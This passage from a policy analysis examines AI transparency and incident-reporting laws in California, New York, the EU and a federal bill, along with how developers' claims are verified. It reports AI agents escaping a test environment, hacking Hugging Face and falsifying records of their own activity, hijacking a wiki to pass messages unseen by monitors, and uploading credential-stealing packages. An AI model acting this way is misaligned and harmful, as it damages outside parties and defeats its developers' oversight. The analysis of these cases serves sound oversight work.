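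Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government would check. Senator Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around this idea the next month (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The bill later lost many of its verification requirements, including the duty to hire an outside evaluator. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 generally focused more on transparency and less on liability.

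The remaining requirements added little burden for the largest developers, because they already published frameworks. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, but added that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. CSIS concludes from its comparison of state bills that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that resembled existing company practice became law.

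The Collingridge dilemma also offers a principled argument for disclosure, which produces evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, and Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to build the information base for later policy. If that is the purpose, the rules would probably get stricter as evidence comes in, whereas they would stay roughly the same if disclosure was only the most that industry would accept. Events in 2026 fit the first account better. Illinois added mandatory audits to its version of the law, and CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California passed two laws on independent AI audits in September.

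### What the disclosures have shown

The longest record of what companies disclose comes from an annual index that scores them out of 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The years aren't strictly comparable, because much of the rise in 2024 came from companies writing reports specially for the index, and in 2025 the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But most companies that were scored in both 2024 and 2025 also did worse in 2025. OpenAI fell 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

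Companies were most secretive about training data, compute, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memory. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose this. Wan and colleagues finished before SB 53 took effect, so their scores are a baseline for what companies disclose without it. They also report that the index's first edition influenced the EU's transparency rules and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in Congress in December 2023. The bill would have had the FTC set standards for what developers publish about their models and training data, but it didn't pass before that Congress ended.

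Voluntary promises led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) provides the best evidence that legal deadlines change what companies write. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The panel of seven experts gave no framework more than a B-minus. xAI got a D, and had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company,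 had published no framework.

Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and its panel's grades are opinions, but anyone can check whether a company has changed a published pledge. SB 53 doesn't forbid such changes, but it requires large developers to publish and justify them, so the public can at least see them.

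The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

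OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy, only proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding of a breach appears to be public. Outsiders could raise the question because OpenAI had published both its promise and its test results, but they couldn't settle it without knowing the results of internal evaluations and what the company had meant by its wording.

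### Vague plans and security risks

Under SB 53 a company writes the rules that the state then enforces against it, so it has a reason to write loose ones. A company can easily break a promise to hire an outside reviewer when a model passes a stated score, but a promise to take appropriate precautions is nearly impossible to break. OpenAI's defense relied partly on unclear wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that developers need enormous resources to stay at the frontier, which pushes even a cautious company to put profit first.

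Publication makes vague plans easier to compare with better ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when one developer publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical. Regulators could then make the better practice a minimum requirement, though SB 53 gives no agency the power to do so.

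The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies follow their plans. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations, but regulators still can't count on anyone coming forward, and this alone is a strong reason for outside audits.

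Publication can also be dangerous. A detailed account of a safeguard may help someone defeat it, and a report on a bioweapons test may reveal which steps are hard. Redaction solves most of this problem, but readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer. California could easily fix that by requiring developers to send the unredacted version to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives confidential summaries about developers' internal use of their models.

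### Compelled speech and the fight over AB 2013

In the United States, disclosure laws also face a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to state facts connected with its commercial dealings, but they usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when a law forces a business to express opinions.

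Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in late December 2025, before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, that forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation, and that the law compels speech.

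Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had offered generalities instead of showing what was special about its own. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes the claim of ruin hard to believe. It also stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

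The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued in a brief supporting the state that transparency laws can break up large companies' monopoly on information about their systems and help people make informed choices (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the November 18 hearing, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that upheld other disclosure laws (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). Popular AI found no decision as of November 28, so AB 2013 remains in force. The law has no penalties of its own, and the Attorney General has to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

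One of those recent rulings could matter more to SB 53 than to AB 2013. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) describes a preliminary November 9 ruling on two California climate laws, in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished between disclosing facts and disclosing judgments. The court allowed the state to make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk and the steps taken to reduce it, reasoning that this forced companies to make subjective, ideological assessments.

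A summary of training data resembles the emissions figures because it states facts about what the company did. A safety framework is more like the climate-risk report, because the developer has to assess a disputed danger and explain how it manages that danger. California could answer that frameworks concern the company's own product and that developers choose their own thresholds, so the state isn't forcing an opinion on anyone. That argument is decent, but a company challenging SB 53 could now cite the ruling as precedent, though it doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

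### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic had backed the three state disclosure laws as a way to learn which dangers were real. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the dangers had arrived and it was time to go beyond transparency. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. He compares the models to aircraft, which regulators can ground.

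In his account, disclosure did its job and lawmakers can now build on it. That gives the statutes more credit than his evidence supports, since he relies on what Mythos could do, not on anything a company filed under SB 53. But he does explain that a published report isn't enough once a danger is known, because a developer can describe the danger accurately and release the model anyway.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, after two of its own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The law requires a transparency report only when a model is released, so it had required no public report on those two. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors.

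*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the most detailed outside assessment of SB 53 so far. It defends the law's approach as a beginning but concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Two of its writers have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, one to Anthropic and one to the state office that receives the SB 53 filings.

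## When must a developer report that something went wrong?

Incident reporting covers problems that a developer did not anticipate in its safety frameworks and release reports. The European Union and California already require developers to tell a public authority, usually within days, when a model causes serious trouble, and New York will do the same from January. Several AI accidents in 2026 tested the legal definitions of a reportable incident. Most fell outside the American definitions and fitted the European one only with some interpretation.

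### Learning from accidents or punishing them

Checks before release can't catch every failure, because some abilities emerge only after release and people use general-purpose models in so many settings. Wei and Heim (2025) make this case for reporting in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studies nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that most systems either collect accounts of what went wrong so that others can avoid it, or establish who was responsible so that a regulator can order a correction or impose a penalty. Few do both well, since a company that expects a fine for an honest report has a good reason not to send one.

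The purpose of a reporting rule affects what developers should report. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, are valuable for learning because investigators can study a weakness before it kills anyone. They matter less when the purpose is to fine developers.

A reporting system also works better when several groups can report to it. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7 percent of them and add detail to another 7 percent. Information about AI accidents is also scattered, since the developer has logs of what its agents did and the victim knows what they damaged.

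Lawmakers had few AI reporting rules to copy. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory ones for general-purpose AI, and China's mainly requires companies to report illegal content.

### Definitions and deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. They didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT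 appeared. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, probably because a breach may still be spreading. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

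California uses a narrower definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) materializes and causes harm.
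3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four categories but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. The period begins when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by putting off its decision. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. It keeps the four categories but removes the injury requirement from the first and third, so developers would have to report theft of weights or loss of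 control even if nobody was hurt.

| Rules | Must harm have occurred? | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes under the act; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |
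| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Only in the catastrophic-harm category | 72 hours | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |

All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert law enforcement or, in the two states, another suitable authority. None of the four regimes requires a developer to warn the company or person its model has harmed, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this.

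California requires a report to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Updates are optional. A signatory to the EU's Code must also identify the victims, set out the chain of events and describe its response. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

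The American reports are largely confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and appropriate state agencies, but it can't warn another developer exposed to the same fault. The public will get an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

SB 53's fines, including those for failing to report, apply only to large developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day it failed to report.

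### The Hugging Face break-in

On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In July the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the incident, about 700 joined the attack. The agents also got into the systems of other outside parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

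Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI followed five days later, on July 21. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI and two independent research firms published fuller technical accounts on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), 60 days after the first alert.

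California law probably didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third categories, and nothing on the public record suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out the second. The fourth comes closer to applying, because some agents falsified the records of their own activity, which looks like deception of the developer. The evaluation was testing hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

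It is also unclear whether the main attacker crossed SB 53's compute threshold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attacker as an unreleased research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but public information doesn't settle whether Sol crossed the threshold either. The research model's unreleased status would not have mattered, because SB 53 also applies to models used only in-house. The same would have been true under New York's law, had it been in force.

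The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report if the research model or Sol was above the compute threshold. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, if the June 27 alert had given OpenAI reason to believe that a model had broken out, the report would have been due on June 30, before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued, though, that odd behavior during a test isn't loss of control.

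In the EU, the act's four results don't clearly create a duty to report. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The remaining result is harm to property, which in this part of the act appears to mean physical objects. However, the Commission's guidelines and the Code suggest there was a duty, because both cover serious cybersecurity breaches and give cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the five-day deadline probably applied.

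The act generally applies only to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the research model wasn't one. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also taken part, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty to report, and that a report about Sol would also have to cover the research model. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. If only the research model had been involved, the company would have had a respectable argument that it didn't have to report to the EU.

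### Two months on a German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts, and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found them. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued aims their developer didn't intend.

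The case for a report is even weaker here under the same definitions. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the EU act's four results fits. The Code's five-day rule might apply if taking over someone else's website is a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is hard to call this one serious when the site was abandoned and nothing on it was damaged. If the rule did apply, OpenAI had to report within five days of learning that its agents were involved, so the deadline probably fell well before its public statement.

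OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline. Neither side has publicly said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, or whether the agents ran on a model that the act covers.

SB 53 didn't require a report. The first three categories again don't apply because there was no harm. As for the fourth, the agents did communicate where OpenAI's monitoring missed them, but using an unwatched channel isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and it would be hard to connect 18,000 wiki posts to a catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply under New York's law.

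The FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" category fits better, since OpenAI's agents had spent two months somewhere they weren't meant to be. But the 72-hour reporting period would have started only when OpenAI learned about it, so the rule does little to ensure prompt reporting when a developer isn't checking for such incidents.

### RubyGems and the Anthropic cases

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

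The RubyGems case seems to fit the Code's cybersecurity category better than the German wiki case does, because attempted credential theft is a recognizable attack. But OpenAI reported the wiki case and not RubyGems. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why. If so, a company willing to report other incidents either couldn't tell that it had to report this one or didn't agree that it did. SB 53 would not have required a report unless the packages led to injury or catastrophic damage.

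Anthropic has had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behavior reckless but found no attempt at concealment, which puts the cases outside SB 53's deception category. The law's other three categories require injury or catastrophic damage. At least one case, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, looks like a cyberattack that must be reported within five days under the Code.

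Less dramatic failures can fall below every reporting threshold. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). None of the definitions above clearly covers a false tip that did no damage, but it was a useful warning that the company's controls on live internet access didn't work.

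### Near misses and safe harbors

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it must mention any connected patterns of near misses, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to report a near miss alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention near misses. The FRONTIER Act would cover some of them indirectly through its loss-of-control category.

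The usual argument for including near misses in reporting rules comes from aviation. Pilots and other workers who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss are almost always immune from discipline, and *Congress moves at tech pace* credits this approach with helping commercial aviation reach about one fatal accident per 100 million flights. Aircraft certification, pilot training and independent crash investigations also helped, so the accident rate doesn't show how much immunity contributed.

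AI rules give developers who report incidents much less protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as reporting a data breach in Europe doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The AI Office can still use the report to open an investigation. California's SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but gives developers no immunity, so the state's Attorney General can sue a company if a report reveals that it ignored its own safety framework.

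The Institute for Law & AI suggests a mild version of a safe harbor for Europe. The AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them instead of punishing them. A full safe harbor would be riskier for AI than for aviation. The aviation programs mostly protect individual workers, whose jobs are at stake, while an AI developer is a company that may have profited from cutting corners and could avoid a penalty by reporting the incident. A reasonable compromise would protect a developer from penalties based on a prompt report of a near miss, but not from liability for harm or from penalties for repeating the same failure.

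Reporting rules can also distort training. If developers must file a federal report every time a model escapes, they have a reason to make escapes rarer. They could train models not to try to escape, but they could also end up with models that try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in either case, so a regulator couldn't tell the difference by counting them.

### Proposed repairs

Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and recommend changes to existing law. The recommendations must include a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control of the kind seen at Hugging Face.

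The institute has published detailed amendments in response. Its top priority is to make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm. Developers would report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and so would Anthropic's upload of a malicious package. The wiki would probably qualify as a model getting around controls. These events are observable, so a company wouldn't have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting them.

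A lower threshold could produce a very large number of reports, because models under test often try to get around their restrictions and no networked test environment is completely secure. The state would need to distinguish between an agent that tries a forbidden action and fails and one that reaches the outside world. The institute also proposes that developers report near misses they consider important to public safety, health or national security. This is easier to comply with than a vague objective standard, but a company inclined to play down a problem could decide that it wasn't important.

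The amendments would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without this requirement, companies would benefit from not looking for incidents that a broader definition would make them report. The wiki case, in which outsiders found the agents, is the best argument for this requirement.

To deal with the compute threshold, the institute would require any company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including unreleased ones and those still in training. SB 53 currently only encourages reports on models below 10^26 operations. The change would remove the uncertainty about OpenAI's research model, but it wouldn't cover Cedar, the hypothetical efficient lab, because Cedar has never trained a frontier model. Covering Cedar would also require changing the definition of a frontier developer.

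Reports are of little use if nobody can follow them up. Under the institute's proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. It could also send confidential alerts to other developers with the same vulnerability and add new reportable categories without waiting for legislation. New York's regulator already has some of this flexibility, since it may write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department specify what reports must contain, but the bill grants no power to subpoena documents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

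A federal law could undo California's fixes before they took effect. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers to report frontier incidents, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets. The introduced bill's definition is better than California's present one in that it covers loss of control without injury, but the bill would also prevent California from going further. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, so a stronger California definition could survive it. Lau and colleagues say the revision would also expand federal incident reporting.

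In Europe, the AI Office could clarify several points by amending its guidelines. The institute wants the guidelines to confirm that a model can be the attacker in a reportable breach, and to cover near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. Internal models are harder to cover through guidance, because the act may not support a duty to report on models that a company never put on the market. Voluntary reporting could fill part of this gap. OpenAI has published a framework for sharing information about incidents and called for common global standards, but it can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

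### Protecting employees who speak up

When a company doesn't notice an incident or decides not to report it, regulators may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for disclosing dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The law doesn't mention disclosures to journalists. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law.

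The SB 53 rules are fairly strong for the employees they cover. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to a successful employee. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share disclosures every quarter with directors and officers who are not accused of wrongdoing.

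The weakness of this protection is that it covers employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from catastrophic risk. Suppose one of OpenAI's security staff had disagreed with the decision to continue the evaluation on June 27 and called the Attorney General. The break-in at Hugging Face hadn't happened yet and SB 53 probably didn't require a report, so the employee would have had to connect odd behavior in a test to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The call might have prevented the break-in, but the employee couldn't have been sure of protection.

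The European Union offers a broader route. The European Commission says that people working with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can use the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool to report possible violations securely and in confidence. An engineer wouldn't have to show that a billion-dollar disaster was likely. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a separate channel. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Under the Code, a healthy risk culture includes not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk acquired through work for the company. But the tool is for violations of the act, so when it is unclear whether the act covers an internal model, it is also unclear whether employees can use the tool to report problems with that model.

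New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't protect an employee who did so from being fired. An earlier discussion draft included such protections for the whole industry. Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's report on Trahan's November changes doesn't mention restoring them.

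## Who verifies what developers say, and with what powers?

Safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports all come from the developer, so they are only as reliable as the developer unless someone else checks them. Government testers, private auditors, licensed verification organizations or evaluators working inside the company could do this. These checkers differ in what they can see, who can dismiss them and which questions they answer. For example, checking that a developer followed its safety plan is much easier than judging whether the plan is good.

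### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, promises to test whether each model could help a novice make a pathogen, and to filter requests about pathogens on any model that could. A compliance auditor checks that Alder ran the test, turned on the filter before release and recorded any exceptions. An auditor who knew little biology could do most of this, and Alder could pass with a filter that blocks only five words. To judge adequacy, someone has to find out whether the test would detect a dangerous model and whether a determined user could get around the filter.

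The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would have different bodies check developers' compliance and judge whether their precautions are adequate. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted report of it. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that precautions would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is an odd test for a safety inspector, because a model that promised enormous economic gains could pass it despite a substantial chance of disaster, and nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. The department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which might give IVOs a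 firmer basis for their assessments.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but the auditing profession may still be immature by then. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, warned that third-party audits depend on measurement methods and assessor institutions that don't exist yet. This is a bigger problem for judging whether a company's promises are adequate than for checking whether it kept them, which auditors can already do.

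### What each checker can see

Government testers mainly examine the model. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private firms lack, which is the best reason to involve them. In the United States, testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five companies, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 added a government review before release. According to PPC Land, a draft of the order gave the government 90 days for the review, but after industry and David Sacks objected, the signed version allowed only 30 days.

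In early August the White House went over the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, companies can submit models up to 30 days before release, the process is confidential, and the framework uses a classified threshold. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company skipped a review that the government wanted.

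Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and using a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute's access depends partly on the company. When it tested coding agents, it could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. That reasoning can show whether a model has identified the task as a possible test, which would make its good behavior less informative.

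The UK institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that can't afford long tests may therefore clear a model that should have raised concern.

Private reviewers see documents and get answers to questions, usually on terms the developer sets. When the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research, it drew on five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Anthropic gave METR much more than the public gets, but it still chose what to hand over.

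An independent verification organization (IVO) would have a legal right to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. A developer that violated its obligations could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then consider an emergency order.

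Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Unlike yearly auditors, they can watch decisions as staff make them. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have challenged the decision on June 27 to keep running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, while an auditor would have read about it months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to include them.

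For now, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out. People who share an office with a company's staff may also start to see things the company's way. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at large banks. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found its supervisors too deferential to the banks.

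| Checker | Who chooses it | What it sees | Main question | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester (CAISI, UK institute) | The government, with the developer's consent | The model, sometimes before release | Is the model dangerous? | Advise the developer and the government |
| Compliance auditor (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | Records of the developer's precautions | Did the developer follow its plan? | Report to the public and regulators |
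| IVO (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from licensed bodies | Unredacted records at any time | Is the plan adequate? | Refer an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Embedded evaluator (voluntary) | The developer | Nearly what an employee sees | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

Outside testing can also cause accidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces three of Anthropic's break-ins to a configuration mistake at Irregular, which was running tests for it. Anthropic gives outside cyber evaluators models with weaker safeguards, because the usual filters would hide what a model can do (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). A law that increased the number of testers would also increase the number of places where such models run, so it should set security standards for testers too.

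### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
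2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The promise covers training as well as deployment, whereas California requires transparency reports only at release. But the outside auditor checks only compliance, and none of the four layers calls for an outsider to judge whether the controls are strong enough.

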